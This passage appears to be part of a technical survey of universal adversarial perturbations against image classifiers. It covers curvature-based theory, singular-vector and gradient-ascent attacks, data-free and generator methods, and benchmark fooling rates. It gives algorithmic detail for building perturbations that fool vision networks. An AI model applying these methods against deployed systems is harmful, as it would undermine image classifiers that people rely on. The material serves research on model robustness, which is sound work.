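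## 2017–2018: explaining universal perturbations by the shape of the decision boundary

Correlated boundary normals can explain why a random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace fooled CaffeNet on 38% of images, but not why an optimised vector of the same length fooled it on 85%. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that curvature explains the difference. On their account, the decision boundaries around different images bend towards those images along the same few directions, so a vector along one of these directions, with either sign, crosses most of the boundaries. They proved one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones, then tested the curved model on a small network.

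Moosavi Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues later retitled their preprint, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, as *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), and presented it under the new title in 2018 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Both versions of the preprint contain the same two theorems and the same experiments, and the conference abstract makes the same claims. Moosavi Dezfooli restated both theorems unchanged in his doctoral thesis, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (2019).

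To simplify the formulas, both theorems assume that every image lies at distance 1 from its nearest boundary. Lengths below are therefore multiples of that distance, except where a norm is given in pixel values for comparison. The authors note that the results extend easily to images at different distances.

### Flat boundaries

Let $r(x)$ be the shortest perturbation that changes the label of $x$. Since it has length 1, it is also the unit normal to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, adding $v$ takes $x$ across it once $r(x)^\top v \ge 1$. The theorem concerns a universal direction, so $v$ can have either sign, and the condition becomes $|r(x)^\top v| \ge 1$. The flat model assumes that if $v$ meets this condition and is no longer than some length $\rho$, then $x+v$ or $x-v$ has a different label from $x$. This restricts only the boundary near $x$, so the scores on either side of it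 may still be highly nonlinear functions of the image.

Now suppose that one subspace $S$ of dimension $m$ contains most of every normal, so that $\|P_S\, r(x)\|_2 \ge 1 - \xi$ for almost all images. Here $\xi$ measures how far the normals stray from the subspace, and is not the budget from the previous section. If the flat model holds out to the length on the right, there is a vector $v$ with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\xi)}$$

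such that $x+v$ or $x-v$ has a new label for at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. The $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

To prove this, the authors draw $v$ at random from the vectors in $S$ whose length $\rho$ equals the bound. For a given image, only the part of the normal inside $S$ affects the product $r(x)^\top v$, because $v$ lies in $S$. That part has length at least $1-\xi$. A random unit vector in $m$ dimensions has a component of roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ along any fixed direction, and by a standard inequality this component is smaller than $\delta/\sqrt{em}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Multiplying this threshold by $\rho$ and by $1-\xi$ gives exactly 1, so either $v$ or $-v$ works for this image with probability at least $1-\delta$.

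The same is true of almost every image. The share of images fooled, averaged over all choices of $v$, is therefore at least $1-\delta$, so at least one $v$ fools at least that share. An attacker can look for such a vector by drawing random vectors from $S$ and keeping one that fools many images.

With $m = 100$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\xi = 0$, the normals lie entirely in a 100-dimensional subspace and the aim is to fool 80% of images. The bound is $\sqrt{271.8}/0.2$, or about 82. Random noise in the full space of a 224 by 224 colour image starts to fool a typical image at a length of order $\sqrt{d} \approx 388$. Comparing 82 with 388 understates the subspace's advantage, because noise must be longer still to fool 80% of images. Setting $m = d$ in the theorem's formula gives about 3,200 for the full space, so the subspace shortens the vector by a factor of $\sqrt{d/m} \approx 39$.

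The constant in the theorem is larger than necessary. In 100 dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along a fixed direction is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its size exceeds 0.025 in 80% of cases. A length of about 40 is therefore enough. In CaffeNet's pixel units, this is a norm of about 2,000, the length of the vectors in the 2016 test.

Linear classifiers with $L$ classes satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly. The normal to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is parallel to $w_i - w_j$, the difference of their weight vectors, and these differences span at most $L-1$ dimensions. With $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is about 25 for ten classes and 261 for 1,000 classes. For two classes the bound is 8.2, which is far from tight because all the normals are parallel and a vector of length 1 along them is enough.

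The authors considered the bound too weak for deep networks, noting that the subspace needed to hold the normals typically has more dimensions than there are classes. For an ImageNet network, that puts the bound above 261. In CaffeNet's pixel units, the bound would exceed 13,000, while the actual universal perturbation has size 2,000. Such a large upper bound is consistent with a much shorter vector but cannot explain it. The theorem also establishes only a universal direction, while a universal perturbation has to work with a single sign.

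### Curved boundaries

An image near a decision boundary is like a person standing in a field, one step from its edge. If the edge is straight, walking parallel to it never leads out of the field, and walking slightly away from it leads farther in with every step. If the field is a disc with a radius of 50 steps, walking sideways leads out after $\sqrt{99}$ steps, or about 10, whether the person turns left or right. Heading slightly inwards also leads out, a little later. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a boundary positively curved when it bends around the image in this way. If it bends the other way, walking sideways takes the person farther from the edge.

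In high dimensions, adding a random vector to an input moves it almost parallel to a flat decision boundary, so the input gets little closer to the boundary. If the boundary is positively curved, this sideways movement can also carry the input across it, whether the vector is added or subtracted.

To make this precise, the curved model uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, of the difference between the two class scores. The Hessian describes how the gradient of this difference turns from point to point. Let $\alpha$ be the length of the gradient where the boundary is closest to $x$. The model assumes that the label of $x+v$ differs from that of $x$ whenever $v$ is no longer than $\rho$ and

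$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,(v-r)^\top H\,(v-r) + r^\top (v-r) \ge 0,$$

where $r$ stands for $r(x)$. Without the first term, this is the flat condition $r^\top v \ge 1$. The definition in the preprints prints the inequality the other way round. Under that version, an unperturbed image would usually satisfy the condition with $v = 0$ and would have to have a different label from itself, so it must be a misprint. The proof uses the direction given here.

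The theorem needs a subspace $S$ of dimension $m$ in which most directions are positively curved for almost all images. More exactly, for each image, at least a share $1-\beta$ of the unit vectors $v$ in $S$ must satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,u^\top H\,u \ge \kappa\,\|u\|_2^2 \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in the plane spanned by } r \text{ and } v,$$

with the same $\kappa > 0$ for all images. If the curved model holds far enough out, then there is a single vector $v$ with

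$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

that changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of images. This is a universal perturbation in the strict sense, with one sign for every image.

The proof again draws a random vector of length $\rho$ from $S$. For most such vectors, the left side of the model's condition is at least $\kappa\|v-r\|_2^2 + r^\top v - 1$, which is close to

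$$\kappa\rho^2 + r^\top v - 1.$$

The first term is the gain from curvature, and it is the same for $v$ and $-v$. The second may be negative, but a random vector rarely points strongly away from the boundary. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the second term subtracts at most $\rho\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)/m}$. The vector therefore fools the classifier once $\kappa\rho^2$ exceeds 1 plus this amount. Solving for $\rho$ gives the bound, in which $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ is the length needed by a vector exactly perpendicular to the normal, and the rest is the extra length needed in case the vector points away from the boundary.

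In the limiting case, where the second derivatives equal $\kappa$ exactly, the boundary in each plane is a circle of radius $1/(2\kappa)$. The field in the example corresponds to $\kappa = 0.01$. The paper gives the radius as $1/\kappa$ because its quadratic formula omits a factor of one half, which changes the constants but not the argument.

The next table gives both bounds for $\delta = 0.2$, with $\xi = 0$ and $\beta = 0$.

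| Boundary model | $m = 10$ | $m = 100$ | $m = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, sign chosen for each image | 26 | 82 | 261 |
| Curved, $\kappa = 0.1$ (radius 5) | 9.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Curved, $\kappa = 0.01$ (radius 50) | 78 | 31 | 17 |
| Curved, $\kappa = 0.001$ (radius 500) | 710 | 246 | 99 |

With 100 dimensions, the curved bound is lower than the flat one if the radius is below about 150 times the distance to the boundary. Adding dimensions to the subspace makes a random vector less aligned with each normal. This raises the flat bound, because a vector can cross a flat boundary only by aligning with the normal. It lowers the curved bound, because weaker alignment reduces the risk that the vector heads away from a positively curved boundary. However, the boundary must also curve positively along most of the added directions.

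The conditions are easier to meet than those of the flat theorem in one respect, since the normals can point anywhere. But they are still demanding, because the quadratic description has to hold out to the full length of the perturbation, which is 31 times the distance to the boundary for $m = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.01$. Second derivatives at one point usually describe a function well only close to that point. The authors acknowledged that their assumption is "more global" than the usual notion of curvature, which depends only on the boundary's shape near the point where it is measured.

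The inequality with $\kappa$ must also hold for every $u$ in the plane, including $u = r$. The second derivative along the normal has little to do with how the boundary curves, which depends on directions along the surface. A network could therefore have strongly curved boundaries and still fail the theorem's condition.

The authors warn that the curved theorem does not generalise the flat one. As $\kappa$ falls to zero, the curved bound grows without limit instead of approaching the flat bound.

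### Directions in which the boundary bends for many images

To test whether real networks have such a subspace, the authors used LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. These images have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $d = 3{,}072$. For each of 100 training images, they computed the Hessian at the nearest point on the decision boundary. They removed each Hessian's component along the normal, which leaves only bending along the surface, and averaged the 100 matrices.

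The eigenvectors of this average with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the boundary bends most strongly towards the images, on average. The first $m$ of them span a subspace called $S_c$. A few images with extreme curvature can give a direction a large eigenvalue, so the authors also measured the average curvature along random directions in $S_c$ at the boundary points of 1,000 new images from the validation set. It was strongly positive when $m$ was small. This supports the claim that images share curved directions, although an average doesn't show what fraction of directions satisfies the theorem's inequality for each image.

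The theorem predicts that a random vector from $S_c$ should act as a universal perturbation. With small $m$, such vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of the validation images when scaled to one fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar rate. This method used 100 and needed no further optimisation once the subspace was found.

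They repeated the test with random vectors from $S_f$, the subspace spanned by the leading singular vectors of the matrix of boundary normals. On LeNet, these vectors had lower fooling rates than random vectors of the same length drawn from the directions of shared curvature.

As a further check, the authors plotted the boundary in planes containing an image's normal and a universal perturbation that the 2016 algorithm had found for LeNet or CaffeNet. That algorithm searches only for changes of label, so nothing in it favours curved directions. The boundary was still highly positively curved in these planes. In planes containing a random direction instead of the perturbation, it was very flat by comparison. The authors attribute this flatness to the boundary's principal curvatures (measures of its bending along perpendicular directions on the surface), most of which are close to zero.

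Both observations can be true because curved directions are rare. On average, 100 curved directions contain only about 3% of a random vector's squared length on CIFAR-10, and 0.07% on a 224 by 224 colour image. The boundary can therefore look flat in random planes even if it bends sharply in a small subspace.

Different networks seem to share some of the curved directions. The authors computed $S_c$ separately for LeNet and for NiN ("Network in Network"), another convolutional network, and measured the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains when the vectors must be perpendicular to those already chosen in their subspace. The first few angles were very small, unlike those between two random subspaces.

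For ImageNet, they computed the subspace on CaffeNet and plotted the decision boundaries of VGG-16 along one fixed direction in that subspace. Most of these boundaries curved positively. They concluded that shared curvature explains why universal perturbations transfer between networks. This explanation can only be partial, because the plots cover few images and the CaffeNet perturbation fooled VGG-16 on only 39.9% of the validation set in 2016.

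### How well the evidence supports curvature

If each image had only one flat decision boundary nearby, random vectors could fool at most half of the images on average. The 85% fooling rate is strong evidence against this simplest flat-boundary hypothesis.

However, several flat boundaries could also produce a high fooling rate. Even in a linear classifier, a vector that pushes every image into one class changes 90% of the labels when there are ten balanced classes, as in CIFAR-10, and its negative usually does the same with a different class. Flat boundaries facing different directions can enclose an image much as a curved boundary would. The curvature measurements help distinguish the two explanations because they use the score difference between two classes, so the boundaries of other classes don't affect them.

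Correlated normals and shared curvature are also less independent than the two models imply. When a surface bends along some direction, moving along that direction tilts the normal towards or away from it. Directions of strong curvature should therefore also appear among the normals of different images. The better performance of $S_c$ shows that ranking directions by curvature is more useful than ranking them by how well the normals line up, but the two subspaces may share some directions.

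The paper did not use the measured curvature to predict the length of a universal perturbation, which would have been a stricter test. One can estimate how much curvature the theorem would need. If random noise has to be about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ times the distance to the boundary, the LeNet perturbations were about 11 times that distance. For a rate of 85% with $m = 100$ and $\beta = 0$, the theorem's bound falls to 11 when $\kappa$ is about 0.038. The boundaries would then have to bend around almost every image with a radius of about 13 times the image's distance from the boundary. The published average curvature cannot confirm this. Its sign shows which way the boundary bends, but its formula does not divide by the gradient's length, so its size is not comparable with $\kappa$.

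The 2017 paper attributes universal perturbations to large curvature in the decision boundary. This reversed an earlier view, partly held by the same researchers. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial perturbations on networks being too linear, and Fawzi and colleagues had explained their 2016 results by nearly flat boundaries. The flatness and curvature explanations can both be right because they concern different attacks. A flat boundary is enough for a short perturbation made for one image, or a perturbation chosen within a random subspace, but curvature matters when one vector has to cross the boundaries of many images with the same sign.

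The proof of the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law assumes that the curvature is bounded in every direction and at every point. A network curved as strongly as the 2017 account requires would violate this assumption, yet the law fitted the measurements closely. This suggests that the assumption is stricter than necessary, and that the result for random subspaces depends on the curvature in typical directions rather than the largest curvature anywhere.

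In his thesis, Moosavi Dezfooli added plots of planes in which the boundary curves sharply, alongside a random plane in which it is nearly flat. He also reported that a numerical calculation confirmed that the curvature is concentrated in few directions. The thesis also develops a defence that trains networks to have lower curvature, which makes them comparably robust to networks trained on adversarial examples. That result makes curvature more plausible as a cause of adversarial weakness in general, but it concerns perturbations computed separately for each image.

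In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert objected that the theory's conditions are hard to verify. Checking them requires the curvature at the boundary point closest to each image. Finding that point means solving the unrestricted attack exactly, and methods such as DeepFool only approximate the solution. They also objected that the theory guarantees a universal perturbation only inside a subspace aligned with the model's gradients. The second objection applies to the flat theorem but not to the curved one, which makes no assumption about the normals. Their own theory relates an attack's success to how well its subspace aligns with gradients at the images themselves, which are much easier to compute.

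Dohmatob and colleagues also found that in trained networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, the gradient was nearly constant in a neighbourhood of each input. Near-constant gradients mean nearly flat boundaries, so this finding fits poorly with strong curvature. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the neighbourhood, since a universal perturbation can be ten or more times as long as the distance to the nearest boundary, and the gradient may change considerably over that length. Their experiments included two-layer networks on simulated data and a task with only two MNIST digits, so the finding does not settle whether large image classifiers have strongly curved boundaries.

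ReLU networks such as CaffeNet and VGG-16 raise a more basic difficulty with measuring curvature. Their scores are piecewise linear, so second derivatives are zero inside each piece and undefined at the folds between pieces. Their boundaries can still bend around an image, as the plots show, but only at the folds. Curvature therefore has to be measured as the change in the gradient over a chosen distance, and the value can depend on that distance. For universal perturbations, the relevant distance is the length of the perturbation.

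The main quantitative test in 2017 used one small network with 3,072 input dimensions. For ImageNet, the evidence is mostly plotted cross-sections of the decision boundaries of CaffeNet and VGG-16. All four networks the paper examined are convolutional, so the results do not show whether the boundaries of vision transformers, which are also vulnerable to universal perturbations, share curved directions in the same way.

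## 2017–2026: other ways to compute universal perturbations

The 2016 algorithm pushes one image at a time across its nearest decision boundary, so it needs thousands of images and many runs of DeepFool. From 2017, researchers computed universal perturbations without searching for decision boundaries. Some maximised the change in one of the network's hidden layers, or the network's average loss over many images. Others maximised the layers' activations without using any images, or trained a second network to produce perturbations. Most kept the ImageNet classifiers and the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 255) from the 2016 experiments, so some of their results are comparable.

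### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the vector that disturbs a hidden layer the most. They presented the method at CVPR in 2018. Let $f_i(x)$ be the output of layer $i$. Its Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of every unit in the layer with respect to every pixel value. For a small perturbation $v$,

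$$f_i(x+v) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,v.$$

A vector that makes the right-hand side large disturbs the layer, and the authors expected the disturbance to carry through the later layers and change the label. To find one vector for many images, they stacked the Jacobians of a small batch of images into one tall matrix $J$ and solved

$$\max_v \|Jv\|_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_p = 1.$$

They call the solution the $(p,q)$-singular vector of $J$ and call the maximum its singular value. When $p = q = 2$, it is the ordinary leading singular vector. They chose $p = \infty$ to suit the pixel budget and multiplied the solution by 10 to use the full budget.

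The power method is a standard way to find a leading singular vector by repeated multiplication. Khrulkov and Oseledets used a version that works for other norms. For $p = \infty$, each step is as follows.

1. Compute $y = Jv$, the change in every hidden unit for every image in the batch.
2. Replace each entry $y_k$ with $\mathrm{sgn}(y_k)\,|y_k|^{q-1}$. When $q$ is above 2, this gives extra weight to the units that already change the most.
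3. Multiply the result by $J^\top$. The entry for each pixel now shows whether raising or lowering that pixel would increase the objective.
4. Set each pixel of the new $v$ to $+1$ or $-1$, according to the sign of its entry.

Suppose there are only two pixels and two hidden units, one for each of two images, and the rows of $J$ are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. With $q = 2$, the second step changes nothing. If $v$ starts at $(1, -0.5)$, then $Jv = (2.5, 0)$, which has length 2.5. Multiplying by $J^\top$ gives $(7.5, 2.5)$. Both entries are positive, so the new vector is $(1, 1)$. It changes the hidden units by $(4, 3)$, which has length 5, twice the starting value. Multiplying $(4, 3)$ by $J^\top$ gives $(15, 10)$, which has the same signs, so the method has converged.

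The ordinary singular vector of this matrix points along $(1, 0.62)$. Scaled to the same $\ell_\infty$ limit, it reaches a value of only 4.25, because it changes the second pixel by less than the limit allows.

For a real network, the matrix is too large to store. With 64 images and the first pooling layer of VGG-19, it would take about 30 terabytes. But the method only needs products with $J$ and $J^\top$, which standard deep learning software can compute by automatic differentiation in a fraction of a second.

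Khrulkov and Oseledets computed perturbations from 64 images with $q = 10$ and tested them on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The highest fooling rates were 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50, and the rate depended strongly on the choice of layer.

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooling rate | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, pooling | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
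| Block 3, convolution 1 | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, convolution 2 | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, convolution 3 | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the layer with the smallest of the four singular values gave the best perturbation. The authors nonetheless proposed the singular value as a measure of a network's robustness. They argued that the values are generally largest for VGG-19 and smallest for ResNet50, which roughly matches the order of the best fooling rates. But VGG-16 has a larger singular value than VGG-19 at all four layers in the table, even though its best fooling rate is lower (52% against 60%).

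A singular value depends on the scale of its layer. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten makes the earlier layer's singular value ten times larger but leaves every prediction unchanged. Comparing raw values across layers or networks is therefore a poor way to judge how easily a perturbation will change the label.

The method of Khrulkov and Oseledets needs few images. A perturbation computed from 16 images fooled VGG-19 on 56% of the validation set. Khrulkov and Oseledets also ran the original algorithm on 128 images, which took about 10 minutes and gave a fooling rate of roughly 20%. They estimated that their own method needs about one minute to reach 60% with 32 images.

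With more images, the fooling rate levelled off at about 63%, even with a better choice of $q$. The original algorithm had reached 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000 images. This suggests that the objective limits the singular-vector method, since a large disturbance in an early layer does not always change the label.

The perturbation computed on VGG-19 transferred especially well. It fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, more than the best perturbations computed on those networks (52% and 44%). Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that different networks learn to detect edges in their early layers, and that a perturbation full of edge-like patterns disrupts that detection. The result also shows that the perturbations computed on VGG-16 and ResNet50 were not optimal for those networks.

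The objective has the same value for $v$ and $-v$, so the method finds a universal direction but does not determine its sign. For a single image, with the loss in place of the hidden layer, the solution is the sign of the gradient, up to an overall sign, which is the perturbation used in the fast gradient sign method.

### Sparse vectors and closed-form directions

In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets adapted the method to change only a small share of the pixels. After multiplying by $J^\top$, their algorithm keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It starts with a large $k$ and reduces it as it runs. They computed perturbations from 256 images and changed 5% of the pixels.

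The sparse perturbations fooled ResNet101, ResNet152 and Wide ResNet101 on more than 94% of test images. They fooled two vision transformers less often, DeiT on 43% of images and ViT on 53%, and the convolutional network EfficientNet-B3 least often, on 15%. On ViT, the altered pixels formed a nearly regular grid along the borders between the network's image patches.

The ordinary singular-vector attack reached only 13% to 50% on the same nine networks, but the comparison is unequal. The sparse attack could change its chosen pixels by up to the full range from black to white, while the ordinary attack had to stay within 10/255 at every pixel. If all three colour values of the chosen pixels change by the full range, the sparse perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is 5.7 times the ordinary one's maximum. The experiment shows that drastic changes to a few pixels can fool these networks, but it does not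 show that sparse perturbations are more efficient.

Kuvshinova and colleagues confirmed that attacks on early layers work best. In 2017, Khrulkov and Oseledets had found that a $q$ near 5 was best on VGG-19, but Kuvshinova and colleagues found that raising $q$ lowered the fooling rate of both the sparse and the ordinary attack on most of the newer networks.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, computed singular vectors from attack perturbations instead of hidden layers. Their method takes any attack that computes a separate perturbation for each input, runs it on a few test images, stacks the resulting perturbations as the rows of a matrix, and uses the top singular vector as the universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed the same kind of singular vectors in 2016, but used them to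 explain universal perturbations.

A closely related method works with gradients. For each input, the attacker computes the gradient $q_i$ of the loss and forms the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N q_i q_i^\top.$$

Its top eigenvector is the direction in which the gradients have the largest average squared component. It is also the ordinary singular vector that Khrulkov and Oseledets' method would give if it used the loss in place of a hidden layer.

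In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) tested this closed-form direction on neural networks that recover messages from noisy radio-like signals. They proved that it maximises a simplified form of the attacker's objective, and compared it with gradient ascent, which adjusts one vector step by step to raise the average loss. Both perturbations had a norm of at most 0.1% of the received signal's norm.

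The comparison used the frame error rate, the share of transmitted blocks that the decoder recovers with at least one wrong bit. For CrossMPT, a transformer decoder, on a 49-bit code at the lowest noise level, one block in 50,000 failed without an attack and one in 9,800 failed with random noise of the same norm. With gradient ascent, one in 640 failed, and with the closed-form direction, one in 340. The closed-form direction caused more errors than gradient ascent in all 24 combinations of two decoders, four codes and three noise levels.

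This result is surprising because gradient ascent could have found the same vector. Either its steps stopped short of the best solution, or a higher loss did not always mean more failed blocks. The two methods can also start in quite different directions. Suppose two signals have gradients $(5, 1)$ and $(-5, 1)$. Gradient ascent begins along their average, $(0, 1)$, which raises both losses slowly. The top eigenvector is $(1, 0)$, which at first raises one loss quickly and lowers the other. Such a vector may therefore work on some inputs only when its sign is reversed, and the decoder results don't show whether the eigenvector method would also work better against image classifiers.

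### Gradient ascent on the average loss

In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the search for boundaries with a single objective:

$$\max_{\|v\|_p \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(x_i + v),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss used to train the network. The algorithm draws a mini-batch of images, averages their gradients with respect to $v$, takes a step that increases the loss, and projects $v$ back onto the budget. Each step uses many images at once, which suits graphics processors.

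The average loss is an imperfect substitute for the fooling rate. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It has no upper limit, so a perturbation can score well by making the network extremely wrong about a few images. Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped each image's loss at a value $\beta$:

$$\hat{\ell}(x_i+v) = \min\{\ell(x_i+v),\, \beta\}.$$

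In an example with four images and ten classes, one perturbation gives the first image a loss of 40 and the other three a loss of 0.1 each. It causes one error, and its average loss is about 10.1. Another perturbation gives all four images a loss of 3. The correct class then has a probability of 5%, so some other class must have a higher probability, and the network misclassifies all four images. The average loss is only 3, so maximizing the uncapped objective selects the first perturbation. Capping each image's loss at $\beta = 9$ lowers the first perturbation's average to about 2.3, so maximizing the capped objective selects the second.

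Shafahi and colleagues tested the cap on Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, and found that the attack worked better with a cap of $\beta = 9$ than with no cap. At this setting, an image stops contributing to the gradient once the probability of its correct class falls below about 0.012%.

The type of step also matters. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8, plain gradient steps reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 42.6%. Steps that used only the gradient's sign reduced it to 13.8%, and the momentum and Adam optimisers did about as well.

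For ImageNet, they gave their method and the original algorithm the same 5,000 images and the same ten passes through them.

| Measure | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the original algorithm's perturbation | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy under the gradient-ascent perturbation | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time for the original algorithm | 9,856 seconds | 6,076 seconds |
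| Time for gradient ascent | 482 seconds | 953 seconds |

Gradient ascent was about 20 times as fast as the original algorithm on GoogLeNet and 6 times as fast on VGG-16, and its perturbations were more effective. The comparison is fair for a fixed number of passes, but the original algorithm might have improved with more.

These accuracies give only a lower bound on the fooling rates. VGG-16's accuracy fell by 48.4 percentage points, so the perturbation changed its predicted label for at least 48.4% of images. The fooling rate could be much higher, because changing one wrong label to another doesn't affect accuracy.

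Gradient ascent needs more data than the singular-vector attack does. Shafahi and colleagues found that it became much more effective once the number of training images exceeded the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. When Kuvshinova and colleagues ran it with 256 images, it fooled their nine networks on only 8% to 19% of images. The ordinary singular-vector attack did better on all nine with the same budget, though Kuvshinova and colleagues had searched for its best layer and value of $q$ on each network. But Ye and colleagues produced a strong perturbation using only 32 images and altered copies of them.

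### Perturbations computed without images

An attacker may have a copy of a network without having its training data. Mopuri, Garg and Babu introduced the first data-free method, Fast Feature Fool, in 2017. It feeds the perturbation alone into the network and tries to make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible. If $\bar{f}^i(v)$ is the mean activation of layer $i$, after negative values have become zero, the method minimises

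$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{f}^i(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The idea is that a perturbation that causes strong, meaningless activity by itself will also drown out the features of a real image.

Because the objective is a product of the layers' mean activations, a perturbation has to activate all the layers to score well. Mean activations of 4 and 0.01 have a larger sum than activations of 1 and 1, but their product is only 0.04, compared with 1.

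*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) developed this into GD-UAP, which replaces the mean activation with the $\ell_2$ norm of the layer's activations. The perturbation soon reaches the pixel limit, so the algorithm halves it from time to time to make room for further changes. If the attacker knows the mean and spread of the training data, GD-UAP can add the perturbation to random noise with the same statistics, and it can use real images when they are available. Because the objective doesn't use labels, it also applies to networks that estimate depth or count people in a crowd.

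Universal perturbations computed without data fool networks much less often. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) collected fooling rates on VGG-19 from the papers that introduced each method. Fast Feature Fool reached 43.6% and GD-UAP 40.9% without any images, compared with 77.8% for the original algorithm. These rates come from separate experiments, so the small difference between the two data-free methods means little. Differences in set-up are much less likely to explain the gap of 34 to 37 points between these methods and the original algorithm.

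"Ask, Acquire and Attack" (2018), another method in the survey, recovered most of that loss by making its own training images. It starts with random noise and alters it until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. It repeats this for every class and then optimises perturbations on the artificial images. Its fooling rate on VGG-19 was 72.8%. This suggests that the earlier methods did worse more because their objective ignored the network's predictions than because they lacked real photographs.

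Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, computed perturbations for ImageNet networks from ImageNet images and from Microsoft COCO, a different collection of photographs. The fooling rates were similar when the loss function was the same. An attacker therefore seems to need some varied images, but not the ones used to train the network.

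### Networks that generate perturbations

All the methods so far produce one vector per run. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a second neural network, the generator, to produce as many as the attacker wants. It turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation, which the attacker scales to the budget and adds to an image. Training adjusts the generator's weights and leaves the target network fixed. The loss falls as the image's original class becomes less probable relative to the most probable other class, and it includes a penalty on the perturbation's size. To aim for a particular wrong class, the attacker uses a loss that rewards that class.

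Poursaeed and colleagues published a similar method, Generative Adversarial Perturbations, in 2018. It also handles targeted and untargeted attacks, and works with the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

A generator can fail by ignoring its random input and producing the same perturbation every time. NAG ("Network for Adversary Generation"), also from 2018, adds a term to prevent this. Its loss has two parts:

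$$-\log(1 - p_0) \;-\; d\big(f^i(x+v),\, f^i(x+v')\big).$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability the target network still gives to the image's original label, $v$ and $v'$ are two different outputs of the generator, and $d$ is a distance between the hidden-layer responses they cause on the same image. The first part rewards perturbations that change the label, and the second rewards pairs that affect the network differently.

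The first part also avoids the problem that Shafahi and colleagues solved by capping the loss. This part falls to zero as $p_0$ does, so once an image fools the network, the generator can barely reduce this part further by making the network more wrong about that image.

Chaubey and colleagues list fooling rates on VGG-19 of 84.6% for Hayes and Danezis's generator and 83.8% for NAG, both higher than the original algorithm's rate. However, Weng and colleagues found no significant difference in fooling rate when they trained generators and optimised single perturbations directly under the same conditions, so the higher rates don't show that a generator is a better optimiser. The main benefit of a generator is that it produces varied perturbations, which can help with studying a network's weaknesses or training it to resist more than a few fixed patterns.

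### The strongest methods since 2023

Weng and colleagues' comparison also separated the effect of the loss function from that of the training procedure. For untargeted attacks, the highest fooling rates overall came from a simple loss that reduces the cosine similarity between the network's class scores for the clean and perturbed images. Losses based on the margin between the correct class and the other classes worked consistently well for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

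The usual benchmark now uses five networks, with 10,000 training images for the attacker and the 50,000 validation images for testing. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) compares five methods in this setting. DF-UAP uses a margin loss, Cos-UAP uses the cosine loss, and AT-UAP updates its perturbation with the Adam optimiser. TRM-UAP needs no training data. TSC-UAP, the paper's own method, controls the scale of the texture in the perturbation.

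| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSC-UAP | 96.78% | 91.17% | 97.64% | 97.51% | 92.70% | 95.16% |
| AT-UAP | 97.01% | 90.82% | 97.51% | 97.56% | 91.52% | 94.88% |
| Cos-UAP | 96.50% | 90.50% | 97.40% | 96.40% | 90.20% | 94.20% |
| DF-UAP | 96.17% | 88.94% | 94.30% | 94.98% | 90.08% | 92.89% |
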